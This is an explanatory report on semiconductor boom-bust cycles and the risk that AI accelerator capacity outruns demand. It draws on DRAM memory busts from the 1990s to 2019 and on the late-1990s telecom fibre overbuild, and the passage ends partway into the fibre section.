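# Semiconductor boom-bust cycles and the risk that AI chip capacity outruns demand

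## How chip capacity is built and why it overshoots

Chip sales have grown enormously since the 1960s, but in waves. Companies build factories during a shortage, the new factories open at about the same time, prices fall, and building stops until the next shortage. The industry calls this the silicon cycle. In the 2020s, AI accelerators became the main source of growth. These are chips for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Suppliers are adding accelerator capacity very fast, and the industry's history suggests they could overshoot, meaning they would have more capacity than buyers will take at prices that cover its cost. The likelihood of an overshoot depends a good deal on how long each part of the supply chain takes to grow.

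### What an accelerator needs

A company such as Nvidia designs the processor die, the rectangle of silicon that does the calculating. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, then manufactures it. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced dies. The die processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, which serve as working memory in any computer. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator, which needs a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run it.

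The scarcest of these inputs limits how many accelerators can be made. If a foundry doubles its output of dies while HBM output rises by a fifth, accelerator output rises by about a fifth, and the foundry has spare capacity during a shortage.

Two to three years is a fair working figure for the lead time, the gap between deciding to add capacity and receiving its output. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined about 635 chip factories (fabs) built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. VerWey puts the usual total, including permits and preparation, at two to four years. Construction averaged 584 days in Japan, while the United States slowed from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. The engineering firm Exyte,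 which also counts design and permits, puts the total at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. In LaPedus's *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?* (2025), an analyst at the trade group SEMI concluded that a company wanting output in 2027 had to start construction in 2025.

That figure overstates the delay for a company with room in an existing building, since VerWey's sample leaves out expansions. The shell of a new fab accounts for only 20 to 40% of its capital cost, and machines make up most of the rest, so a cautious chipmaker can build the shell early and delay the machines until demand is clearer.

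HBM is made in memory factories, so its lead time is similar when those factories are full. Packaging lines are smaller projects and usually quicker to add. A data centre can be built in a year or two, but connecting it to the electricity grid may take longer, and the delay varies widely by location.

### Why factories keep running in a slump

Most of a chip factory's costs are fixed, meaning the owner bears them whether or not the lines run. For example, a chip might cost $100 to make when the factory is full, of which $70 is depreciation (the yearly share of what the building and machines cost) and other fixed expenses, and $30 is materials, power and other running costs. If demand weakens and the price falls to $50, the maker loses $50 on every chip. Stopping the line would save the $30 in running costs but give up the $50 in revenue, increasing the loss to $70. The maker therefore keeps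 producing, as do its competitors, and the price can fall most of the way to $30 before any of them has a reason to stop.

The same arithmetic explains why chipmakers care so much about utilisation, the share of a factory's capacity in use. At half utilisation, the fixed cost per chip doubles to $140, which raises the total cost per chip from $100 to $170.

Old sales records fit this account fairly well. The Register's *Chip market showed steep decline in 1998* (1999) used figures from the research firm Dataquest to report that world chip revenue fell 8.4% that year, with an oversupply of DRAM as one of the main causes. Makers kept shipping at lower prices, and the number of chips sold that year was flat. In Design & Reuse's *Analysts debate if 2001 will be second year ever* (2001), a SEMI statistician could find only one year up to then, 1985, in which unit volumes had fallen.

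The memory slump of 2022–2023 looked similar. The analyst Claus Aasholm, in Evertiq's *Semiconductor supply chain on the edge?* (2026), recalls the large memory companies running at full capacity with negative gross margins. Gross margin counts depreciation as a cost, so it can be negative even when a company sells chips above their running cost, as with the $50 chip above. "Full capacity" is probably too strong, because the memory makers did cut output in 2023, though only after prices had collapsed. Production is also slow to stop. SemiWiki (2022) estimates that a wafer fab holds at least four months of unfinished work that its operators cannot halt.

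When chipmakers build too much capacity, memory makers mainly face a price collapse, while foundries are mainly left with idle production lines. A memory maker sells a standard product and can always find a buyer at some price. A foundry makes each chip to one customer's design, so it has nothing to run when that customer stops ordering.

### Building for a trend that ends

Suppose demand for some kind of chip stands at 100 and has been growing 40% a year. Factories take two years to build, so makers order enough capacity to meet the demand they expect by then, which would be 100 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 196 if growth continued at that rate. If growth instead slows to 10% a year as soon as they order, demand after two years is 100 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 121, and utilisation is 121 ÷ 196, or 62%.

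Demand never fell in this example. It kept growing at a rate most industries would envy, and more than a third of the capacity still has no work. If growth stays at 10% and nobody builds anything more, the surplus takes another five years to disappear. The damage depends heavily on the lead time:

| Lead time | Capacity when it opens | Demand by then | Utilisation | Further years of 10% growth to fill it |
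| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 140 | 110 | 79% | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 196 | 121 | 62% | 5.1 |
| 3 years | 274 | 133 | 49% | 7.6 |

This calculation leaves out some things that would reduce the overshoot. Chipmakers may notice the slowdown after a year and hold back machines, and lower prices bring out some extra demand. But the calculation also assumes that chipmakers together order exactly what the trend requires. If each plans to gain market share, their total orders will be higher.

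Economists call this pattern the hog cycle, after studies of pig farming in the 1920s, or the cobweb model, a name Nicholas Kaldor gave it in 1934. Farmers decide how many pigs to raise based on today's price, but they sell at the price that prevails when the pigs are grown. A high price leads them to raise too many, which pushes the price down, and they then raise too few. Suppose a price $1 above its balancing level leads farmers to raise *s* extra pigs for next season, and the price must fall by $1 for buyers to take *d* more. Next season's price will then be *s*/*d* dollars below balance, so the swings die away if *s* is smaller than *d* and grow if it is larger. Chip buyers respond weakly to price in the short run, since a computer needs a certain amount of memory whatever the memory costs, and this pushes the industry towards large swings. Excess chip capacity can also last much longer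 than a glut of pigs, which is gone within a season, because a factory can go on producing for decades.

In TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* (2026), Dan Hutcheson, who has followed the cycle for decades, finds that excess spending on capacity correlates poorly with the downturns that follow. He attributes the downturns to the long lag between spending and output, combined with unexpected swings in demand, and says the trigger always comes from the demand side. The example above is consistent with his account, since ordering 196 was a sensible reading of the trend and still went wrong. A low ratio of capital spending to sales is therefore weak evidence that a glut is not coming.

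A slowdown hurts companies that sell machines to chipmakers even more. Chipmakers with 100 units of capacity must add 40 in a year to keep up with 40% growth, but only 10 to keep up with 10% growth. If growth slows from 40% to 10%, machine orders fall by three quarters even though chip sales are still rising. Hutcheson's averages show a smaller difference in the same direction, with chip sales falling 8% in a typical downturn and equipment sales falling 20%.

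### Orders that exceed need

Chipmakers see orders, which can differ a great deal from what final customers use. They can therefore misjudge current demand as well as future demand.

For example, a buyer might sell 100 units a month and keep two months' stock, or 200 units. When a shortage begins, the buyer decides that four months' stock, or 400 units, would be safer. It spreads the extra 200 over four months and so orders 150 a month. If the supplier delivers every order, the buyer then has 400 units. When the shortage ends, the buyer's own sales slip by 10%, to 90 a month, and two months' stock, now 180 units, seems enough again. To work off the surplus of 220 over four months, the buyer orders 55 fewer units a month than it sells, or 35.

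| Period | Sales per month | Stock target | Orders per month | Stock at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the shortage | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Shortage, four months | 100 | 400 | 150 | 400 |
| Correction, four months | 90 | 180 | 35 | 180 |
| Afterwards | 90 | 180 | 90 | 180 |

The supplier saw orders rise by half while final sales were unchanged, then fall 77%, from 150 to 35, when final sales fell 10%. Most of the drop came from buyers returning to a two-month target, which would have cut orders to 50 even if sales had stayed at 100. The four months of low orders are an inventory correction, a period in which buyers use up stock by ordering less than they consume.

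The swing gets larger further up the supply chain. If the supplier also keeps two months' stock of a component, based on the orders it receives, it holds 300 components when orders are 150 a month. When orders fall to 35 a month, its target drops to 70. It can then stop buying components for four months and still have 160 left.

This is the bullwhip effect, and the standard analysis is by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Earlier work had put much of the blame on human error. In the "beer game", a classroom exercise in which players run a four-stage supply chain, John Sterman found that orders swing more widely at each stage, and attributed this to players who lose sight of goods they have already ordered. Lee and colleagues built a model in which every buyer is rational and the swing still appears. Sales in their model carry over from one period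 to the next: a fraction *ρ*, between 0 and 1, of any surge persists into the following period. The best order for a buyer who waits *L* periods for delivery is then

$$\text{order} = \text{latest sales} + (\rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{L+1}) \times \text{latest change in sales}.$$

With *ρ* at 0.8 and immediate delivery, a rise of 10 units in sales raises the order by 18. With a lead time of four periods, it raises the order by 37, because the buyer must cover five periods of higher sales. The variance of orders is about 1.6 times that of sales with immediate delivery and five times with the four-period lead time. Long lead times therefore increase the error in chipmakers' factory plans and also distort the orders on which they base those plans.

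Rationing makes the overshoot worse by inflating orders. When a product is short, suppliers often share it out in proportion to orders, so a buyer who needs 100 and expects to receive half will ask for 200. If every buyer does this, each still receives 50, and the supplier's order book is twice the real need. Lee and colleagues prove that rational buyers settle on such over-ordering, and warn that a supplier may learn little about real demand from orders placed during a shortage.

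Double ordering is the form chip buyers know best. A customer places the same order with several suppliers, takes the first delivery and cancels the rest. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee et al., 1997) reports that computer makers did this with DRAM several times in the 1980s. Buyers feared a shortage, so orders surged without a matching rise in consumption. Hewlett-Packard had a similar problem when it rationed its LaserJet III printer. Its managers could not tell real orders from phantom ones, many resellers cancelled once supply improved, and the company lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity.

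If the behaviour is rational, buyers will continue it even when they understand it, so suppliers have to change the terms of sale. Suppliers can allocate scarce goods according to past purchases, or ask to see customers' sales data. They can also limit how much buyers can change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which a buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks ahead, may revise it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and is then bound by it. Long-term supply agreements, now common in the chip industry, apply the same idea over several years and sometimes include prepayments or an obligation to buy.

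### How regular the swings are

The figures below are changes in world chip sales, in dollars, for selected years. The 1985 and 2001 figures come from SemiWiki's *The Semiconductor Market Downturn Has Started*, the 1998 figure from Dataquest, the 2018 figure from I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 13.7% to $468.8B in 2018*, and the 2023 figure from the US Semiconductor Industry Association's factbook, SIA (2024). Most of the others come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which pools chipmakers' sales reports.

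| Year | Change in sales |
| --- | --- |
| 1985 | −17% |
| 1998 | −8.4% |
| 2001 | −32% |
| 2018 | +13.7% |
| 2019 | about −12% |
| 2021 | +26.2% |
| 2022 | +3.3% |
| 2023 | −8.2% |
| 2024 | +19.7% |
| 2025 | +26.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | +127% |
| 2027 (forecast) | +44% |

Growth can reverse within months. Ford (2019), in *Semiconductor Cycle Analysis and the Outlook for Renewed Revenue Growth*, reported that the annual growth rate rose from −4.8% in June 2016 to +22.4% in January 2018, in large part because of memory prices. The 2023 downturn followed the 2021 shortage about as quickly.

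TechInsights counts 14 downturns since 1963, one every 4.4 years on average, but the average is a poor guide to when the next will come. *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle* (Aasholm, 2025) used a normal cycle of 16 quarters, which would have put the peak at the end of 2025. Sales instead rose 31% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. In its forecast for 2024, TechInsights noted that the industry had not had three consecutive years of double-digit growth since 1993–1996. It now has, mostly because of memory chips. Excluding memory, sales are forecast to rise 38% in 2026.

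The severity of a downturn is also hard to predict. In *The Case for a Mild Slowing in 2023*, Hutcheson pointed to calmer swings since 2010 and expected a fall in the low single digits. The actual fall was 8.2%, and by 2026 he was telling readers not to assume the calm was structural.

Forecasters predict chip sales badly even a year ahead, erring both too high and too low. During 2001 Dataquest expected sales to fall 17% that year (Design & Reuse, *Worldwide chip sales to fall 17% in 2001, says Dataquest*, 2001), but by December it estimated a 33% fall (Design & Reuse, *2002 will bring more chip consolidation after worst year ever, says Dataquest*, 2001). In November 2022 WSTS predicted a 4.1% fall for 2023 (*Semiconductor Market Forecast Fall 2022*, 2022), and a few months later it changed that to 10.3% (WSTS, 2023). The largest miss has come in the latest boom. WSTS forecast sales of $975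 billion for 2026 (WSTS, 2025), then raised that to $1.51 trillion in June (WSTS, 2026), and its December figure is $1.80 trillion (EconoTimes, *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). A company deciding whether to build a factory has to look at least twice as far ahead.

### Where a surplus can form

People use the word "glut" for several situations that have quite different effects on the supply of computing power.

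When factory capacity exceeds orders, foundry and packaging lines stand idle, memory makers sell below full cost, and chipmakers and their equipment suppliers bear the loss. Accelerators that nobody orders are not built, so the compute stock (the total computing power of all AI accelerators in service) grows more slowly than the factories would allow. If demand recovers, the lines can be used again unless their owners have closed them or converted them to other products.

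Chipmakers can finish more chips than data centers have the space and power to run. Buyers, or suppliers with unsold stock, then keep accelerators in storage because a building or grid connection is late. The chips add no computing power until the electricity arrives, and they lose value in the meantime as newer designs come out. Stored chips are also inventory that can feed the bullwhip effect, since a buyer with six months' worth has a good reason to cut its next order sharply.

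Data centres can have more computing power in service than customers will pay to use. Revenue then fails to cover what the owners spent, and the owners and their lenders bear the loss. Owners keep existing machines running as long as revenue exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep, for the same reason that a memory factory runs through a slump. Users get cheap computing for a while, and orders for new accelerators nearly stop.

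A surplus at one point in the supply chain can also coexist with a shortage at another. A cloud company may be storing accelerators in a region with no spare electricity while customers elsewhere wait to rent machines, and a foundry that sees only its order book would not know about either.

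## Memory chips: repeated busts from the 1990s to 2019

Memory sales rise and fall more sharply than those of any other major type of chip. In 1996, DRAM revenue fell by nearly 40% while sales of all other chips grew 6%, according to Dataquest figures in Optics.org's *DRAM market down* (2002). Memory makers went through another two severe busts by the end of 2019. The last began when cloud companies, now the main buyers of AI accelerators, cut their orders.

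### Why memory prices swing so far

DRAM chips from different makers are largely interchangeable because the standards body JEDEC specifies how they connect and behave. This leaves makers little freedom in design, and *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022) notes that they generally seek profit through economies of scale instead. Buyers have no reason to pay one supplier much more than another, so the supplier most eager to sell sets the market price.

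Suppose makers have 5% more memory than buyers want at the current price, and each 5% price cut leads buyers to take 1% more. The makers need five cuts to clear the surplus, which lowers the price by 23% in total. The lower price applies to everything they sell, so they ship 5% more memory for 19% less money.

Supply also grows without new factories, because smaller circuits fit more memory on each wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. Jeho Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, a history of the DRAM industry, cites estimates that the move from 70- to 60-nanometre circuits raised output per wafer by about 30%, and the next move by another 40 to 50%. If output per wafer rises 30% while demand for memory rises 20%, makers produce about 8% too much even if they add no wafers.

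No maker can safely stop shrinking its circuits, because smaller circuits also lower the cost per bit (the basic unit of memory). Lee cites a 4-megabit chip that cost about $40 when volume production began and $2 within four years. A maker still producing it at the original cost would have been ruined. When prices fall, each maker therefore tries to end its losses by shrinking its circuits faster, which adds to the surplus.

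### 1996–1998: five fat years that did not come

DRAM led the chip industry's growth from 1993 to 1995, and the launch of Windows 95 raised demand for memory in personal computers. Makers were adding capacity so quickly that Dataquest, publisher of the *1995-1996 DRAM Fab Outlook* (1995), held a briefing in March 1995 on whether PCs could absorb it. But Gene Norrett, the head of Dataquest's semiconductor group, told a conference in Eindhoven that year that the hog cycle in chips was "out to lunch", and forecast that world chip sales would double by 2000. The Dutch trade paper Computable later recalled that memory prices were in free fall about half a year after he spoke.

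The price of the popular 16-megabit chip fell from $70 to $7 in about a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop*. It then recovered to $12–14, but by 1997 it was back at about $8, and Korean makers were trying to raise it again. Tech Monitor reported that Dataquest expected a rise of 50 to 75%, but prices kept falling. Micron, the largest American memory maker, cut its price per megabit by 75% in its 1997 financial year, according to Tech Monitor. The price of its 64-megabit chip fell 60% the following financial year, according to CNNfn's *After the bell* (1998). If that chip was typical, Micron's memory sold for about a tenth of its price two years earlier.

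New supply seems to have been the main cause of the DRAM bust at first. Other computer chips were still selling well in 1996, which would be unlikely if PC demand had collapsed. The Asian financial crisis then hurt demand too, and The Register reported that the DRAM glut hurt the markets for other types of chip in 1998.

In January 1998 the research firm IDC thought Micron was the only company still making money on DRAM, according to Computable's *Einde crisis DRAM-markt voorlopig niet in zicht* (1998). Micron (1998) then reported an operating loss of $207.5 million for the quarter ending in February, compared with a profit of $76.7 million a year earlier. Its memory sales had fallen 36%, from $440 million to $283 million, which CNN Money (1998) attributed mainly to lower prices and partly to slower unit sales. The price per bit fell by much more than 36% over the period, so Micron was probably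 still shipping more bits than a year earlier. One 64-megabit chip holds as much as four 16-megabit chips, so the number of bits shipped can grow even when the number of chips does not.

Motorola and Texas Instruments left the memory business in 1998, according to Computable. Nippon Steel also left the business. It had bought a DRAM maker in 1993 as a growth business, but the unit lost 15.3 billion yen in the year to March 1997. The plant stopped making DRAM that December and became a foundry, and in 1998 Nippon Steel agreed to sell its stake to UMC of Taiwan, according to *90年代後半の日本半導体産業の特色*, a Japanese study of the industry in the late 1990s.

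Prices began to rise in late 1998, nearly three years after the crash. Micron's quarterly sales were back above $1 billion by March 1999, rising from $763 million to $1,026 million (Micron, 1999), and the company made a net profit of $22 million. DRAM sales grew 46% in 1999, and total chip sales passed their 1995 record for the first time that year, according to CIOL (2000). By then Dataquest expected shortages, because chipmakers had spent too little on plants and equipment between 1996 and 1999.

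### 2007–2009: building through the losses

The next race, which Lee's history covers in detail, began with a shortage in 2006. PC sales were stronger than expected, especially in China, and Samsung had moved some DRAM lines to NAND, or storage memory, partly to supply Apple's iPod Nano. Makers also expected Windows Vista, due in January 2007, to at least double the DRAM in each new PC.

The DRAM makers were all making unusually high profits, and credit was easy. Powerchip of Taiwan had an operating margin of 43% at the end of 2006, above Samsung's 31%. Taiwan's financial sector provided the island's DRAM makers with about $25 billion. Elpida of Japan raised its capital spending to $1.2 billion for 2007, planned four factories with Powerchip, and said it would overtake Samsung after 2010.

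Windows Vista did little to increase memory sales, and by April 2007 contract prices had fallen close to makers' running costs. Most makers still kept to their building plans. They had seen Samsung, the largest and lowest-cost producer, stay profitable through slumps that hurt everyone else, and concluded that being larger would make them safer. Samsung defended its position by producing 31% more DRAM in the second quarter of 2007 than a year earlier. The press called this race to expand a "chicken game", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

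The memory bust that followed the release of Windows Vista fits poorly with TechInsights' view that excess spending does not cause downturns. Vista did raise demand for memory less than expected. But makers kept adding output for more than a year after falling prices gave them good reason to stop, and the worst of the financial crisis did not arrive until late 2008.

Revenue did not at first show how large the surplus was. DRAM sales fell just 7%, from $34 billion in 2006 to $31.5 billion in 2007, according to iSuppli figures reported by TechSpot. Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* describes 2007 and 2008 as back-to-back years in which the price per bit fell by half or more. If the price halved in 2007 and revenue fell 7%, makers must have sold about 85% more bits than in 2006.

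In 2008 the price of one standard memory chip fell from $2.29 to $0.58, and some chips sold for less than the materials in them. The industry lost $8 billion in the first three quarters. Makers began to cut output in September, and by March 2009 Promos was using 15% of its capacity and Powerchip 23%, while Samsung was using 89% and Micron 100%. Lee's figures for ten companies, weighted by size, average 67%, so a third of their most modern capacity was idle. Makers cut output heavily only after prices had fallen below running costs, and the weakest companies made most of the cuts.

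Qimonda of Germany declared bankruptcy in January 2009. Elpida received 30 billion yen of public money that year and over 100 billion yen in further loans, mostly from private banks. It still filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012, with debts of $5.6 billion. Micron took it over in 2013. According to Micron's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2019), the company paid 60 billion yen for all of Elpida's shares, under a plan that guaranteed unsecured creditors only 17.4% of what they were owed.

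Recovery took much longer than after 1998. Prices improved in late 2009, but oversupply returned from 2010 to 2012, mainly because makers kept shrinking their circuits, from 60 nanometres to about 30, while PC sales weakened. According to Lee, prices did not stabilise until 2013. The bankruptcies of Elpida and Qimonda changed who owned their capacity but did not remove it from the market. Rexchip, which Elpida had founded with Powerchip, and Inotera, which Qimonda had founded with its Taiwanese partner Nanya, were both making DRAM for Micron in early 2019, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Revenue Took a Turn for the Worse in 4Q18* (2019).

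### Did having only three makers end the cycle?

After Elpida's failure, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron made nearly all the world's DRAM, and many people in the industry thought the worst swings were over. Lee predicted that the cycle "will vanish eventually as the industry becomes more concentrated". He argued that many competitors cannot coordinate their investment, whereas three can each hold back without fear that a newcomer will take their customers. A competitive chip factory cost $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004, and no company had entered DRAM since 2000. Lee's prediction depended on entry continuing to get harder and on no rival technology arriving from outside the industry, and he thought DRAM met both conditions.

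The prediction failed quickly. These are Micron's own figures, by financial year:

| Year | Change in DRAM price | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | −11% | 16.2 | 3.0 |
| 2016 | −35% | 12.4 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | +19% | 20.3 | 5.9 |
| 2018 | +37% | 30.4 | 15.0 |
| 2019 | −30% | 23.4 | 7.4 |

In the first quarter of 2016, less than a year after Lee's paper came out, DRAM revenue fell 16.6% and Micron made an operating loss, even though the three companies had 92% of the market, according to I-Connect007's *Falling Prices Caused Global DRAM Revenue to Drop 16.6% in Q1*. The slump was short, so believers could treat it as an exception, and the boom that followed seemed to support them. Yole Group still credited the big makers with "prudent supply management" in the release that reported the boom's end.

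### 2018–2019: the data centres stop buying

The boom of 2017–2018 came largely from data centres. According to StorageNewsletter's *SK Hynix* (2018), server demand rose rapidly while difficult technology changes and higher equipment costs held back supply. Prices rose for nine straight quarters from the third quarter of 2016. In Micron's 2018 financial year, DRAM sales grew 64% as prices rose about 35% and volumes about 20%. Samsung's operating margin on DRAM reached 70%.

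SEMI's index of memory inventories gave some warning. It had been falling since late 2017, as it had before weak memory sales in 2010 and 2014. But on 25 October 2018 SK hynix (2018) reported record revenue and profit, and said server demand had stayed strong.

The memory market weakened sharply in the last quarter of 2018. Samsung Electronics (2019) warned on 8 January that data-centre customers were adjusting their inventories, which had reduced shipments and prices. Across the industry, DRAM shipments fell 11% that quarter and prices fell 10%, according to Yole's figures in Electronics Media's *DRAM and NAND markets have softened dramatically, but the future remains bright*.

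The three makers' revenue from server DRAM fell 22.7% from the previous quarter, according to TrendForce's *Research Reports* (2019). If server DRAM prices fell by the same 10% as the rest of the market, cloud companies and other server buyers bought only about 14% fewer bits.

Memory makers kept producing far more than they were selling. By March 2019 most suppliers held about six weeks' stock, and PC memory contract prices were heading for a quarterly fall of nearly 30%, the steepest since 2011, according to TrendForce's *Q1 DRAM Contract Prices Witness Sharpest Decline Since 2011* (2019). Contracts gave suppliers little protection. Server memory contracts had usually fixed prices for a quarter, but suppliers anxious to clear stock had begun negotiating prices monthly, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Contract Prices to Fall by Over 20% QoQ in 1Q19*.

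SK hynix published enough detail to separate changes in revenue from changes in volume. SK hynix (2019) reported a small first drop in shipments for late 2018. In April 2019 the company reported a larger drop, which it blamed on the season and on "conservative server purchases". Shipments then recovered because phone and PC makers bought more, according to the company's results in TechPowerUp (2019). Some data-centre customers returned in the third quarter (SK hynix), and growth continued in the fourth (SK hynix, 2020). The first three columns of figures below come from multiplying these quarterly changes together, with the third quarter of 2018 set to 100.

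| Quarter | DRAM bits shipped | DRAM price | Implied DRAM revenue | Company operating profit (trillion won) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2018 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.47 |
| Q4 2018 | 98 | 89 | 87 | 4.43 |
| Q1 2019 | 90 | 65 | 59 | 1.37 |
| Q2 2019 | 102 | 49 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Q3 2019 | 125 | 41 | 52 | 0.47 |
| Q4 2019 | 135 | 39 | 52 | 0.24 |

At the end of 2019, SK hynix was shipping 35% more memory than at the peak and earning about half as much for it. Shipments fell by a total of 10% over two quarters but were back above their old level by mid-2019. Micron had a similar year. Its DRAM sales fell 28% while prices fell about 30%, which implies slightly higher volume. Its total cost of goods sold rose only from $12.5 billion to $12.7 billion, so nearly all the lost revenue came out of profit. Gartner (2020) estimated that industry-wide DRAM revenue fell 37.5% in 2019. Despite that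 fall, computers probably gained more memory in 2019 than in the year before.

Suppliers' accounts suggest that data centres stopped buying memory because cloud companies had bought ahead of need during the shortage and were running down their stocks. Micron also mentions a shortage of processors, which servers need before they can use memory. The speed of the recovery supports the inventory explanation, since DRAMeXchange's *Demand for Preemptive 3Q19 DRAM Shipment Rises* (2019) found buyers' stocks back at fairly healthy levels in the second half of 2019. The trade war made the downturn worse but came too late to have started it. Micron did not suspend shipments to Huawei, which accounted for 12% of its revenue that year, until May.

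Forecasters underestimated the slump. In late 2018, DRAMeXchange expected prices to fall 15 to 20% in 2019 (TechPowerUp, 2018). By the following July, Gartner (2019) was forecasting a 42% fall.

SK hynix responded to the downturn by cutting its investment from 17 trillion won in 2018 to 12.7 trillion in 2019, according to Ki-min Lee (2020), in *SK Hynix "No Major Changes in Conservative Investment and Production Strategy"*. It also converted part of a DRAM factory to image sensors. Industry revenue rose 4% in the third quarter of 2019, after three quarters of decline, though some of that came from shipments brought forward to avoid US tariffs. SK hynix's profits took far longer to recover. Its operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019, and rose to only 5.0 trillion in 2020, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2021). It did not beat its 2018 record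 until 2024 (SK hynix, 2025).

By late 2018 the three makers had 96% of DRAM revenue, so the bust is strong evidence against the idea that consolidation had ended the cycle. Three companies can avoid a race like the one in 2007, but they still compete and have to guess demand years ahead. Samsung had kept its prices up in late 2018 and lost market share, and TrendForce expected it to cut prices more sharply to stop the loss.

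Consolidation may have made the bust milder. Nobody went bankrupt, and SK hynix made an operating profit in every quarter of 2019, whereas most of the industry had lost money in 2008. But the makers also entered the slump with very high margins, so it is hard to tell how much consolidation helped. The heavy losses of 2022–2023 suggest it didn't help much. Fortune's *Memory chip sector suffering rout despite vows to escape boom bust cycle* (2023) noted that Samsung had typically kept spending through downturns to come out ahead of its rivals. The same three companies dominate the market in 2026, when AI demand has made memory scarce and expensive again. Forecasters cited in *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) expect supply to stay tight through 2027.

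## The telecom-fibre overbuild of 1996–2002

In the late 1990s, US telecom carriers overbuilt on a larger scale than memory makers did. They laid optical fibre, strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light, for internet traffic that many of them expected to grow more than tenfold a year. Traffic was only doubling each year, and better optical equipment multiplied the data each strand could carry. By the end of 2002, most of the new long-distance carriers were bankrupt, although Americans were sending more data than ever.

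### Why so many carriers built at once

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traces the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. The main regulatory change was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let local and long-distance telephone companies into each other's markets and opened both to newcomers. The Act probably sped up a boom that was starting anyway. Gasman (2005), in a report for the Cato Institute, dates the rise in equipment sales to the mid-1990s, when deregulation was still only expected. Long-distance fibre was growing slowly at that point, by about 8% in 1995, according to the US telecom regulator (FCC, 1996).

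Thirteen new carriers opened long-distance fibre networks in North America between 1997 and 1999, according to Lightwave's *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America* (2000). AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom owned nearly three quarters of long-distance fibre in 1996 and 30% by 1999. Some entrants already had land to bury cable in. Qwest began as part of the Southern Pacific Railroad, and Williams ran gas pipelines. Others leased space in another company's ducts, or unused strands in its cables, typically for 20 years, which helped that company pay for the trench.

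Money was easy to raise. Hecht recalls in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that a speaker in March 2001 counted some $250 billion in dubious loans for new fibre. Gerena writes that so many companies were digging up the same streets in Washington that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching.

In the table below, total investment comes from USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). The wireline part, which excludes mobile and cable companies, comes from Brogan's *Latest Data Show Broadband Investment Surged in 2013* (2014). Route miles come from Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004) and cover only national long-distance networks.

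| Year | Total investment ($bn) | Wireline investment ($bn) | Route miles owned | Route miles including shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 55.1 | 39 | 100,943 | 104,444 |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 45 | 115,068 | 134,510 |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 51 | 140,409 | 190,311 |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 66 | 174,575 | 281,023 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 79 | 199,551 | 355,054 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 68 | 210,516 | 396,125 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 34 | – | – |
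| 2003 | 57.0 | 27 | – | – |

Investment more than doubled in four years and then halved in three. No later year through 2024 matched 2000, even without adjusting for inflation. The highest figure after 2001 was $102.4 billion, in 2022, and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts 2024 at $89.6 billion. These totals include local networks as well as long-distance fibre.

Hogendorn argues that carriers did not dig too many routes, and that prices collapsed because owners leased so much fibre and duct space to their rivals. The argument rests on the gap between owned and shared miles. Judged by all the routes they could use, the 19 national networks in 2001 competed like about 15 companies of equal size, but judged by the routes they owned, they competed like about eight.

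That may well be right about the trenches, but the number of strands in a trench can vary. Lightwave reports that the average new cable had 38 strands in 1997 and 90 in 2000. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reports that US long-distance fibre, counted by strand, grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. After inflation, the industry's revenue grew by no more than about 7% in any year of that period. Even on Hogendorn's narrower count, revenue per owned mile fell by about a third.

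Hogendorn also tests whether carriers were racing to build before their rivals could. Small carriers tended to expand in the years when their rivals did, while the largest tended to hold back, as one would expect if small carriers were trying to claim the market first. The evidence is fairly weak, though stronger for shared routes than for owned ones. Still, the pattern resembles the DRAM makers' race of 2007, in which smaller companies expanded because they thought size would protect them.

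### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Internet traffic did briefly grow by about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online, according to Dreazen's September 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, used the scattered data that network operators had released to show that growth had returned to about 100% a year by early 1997, the same rate as in the early 1990s.

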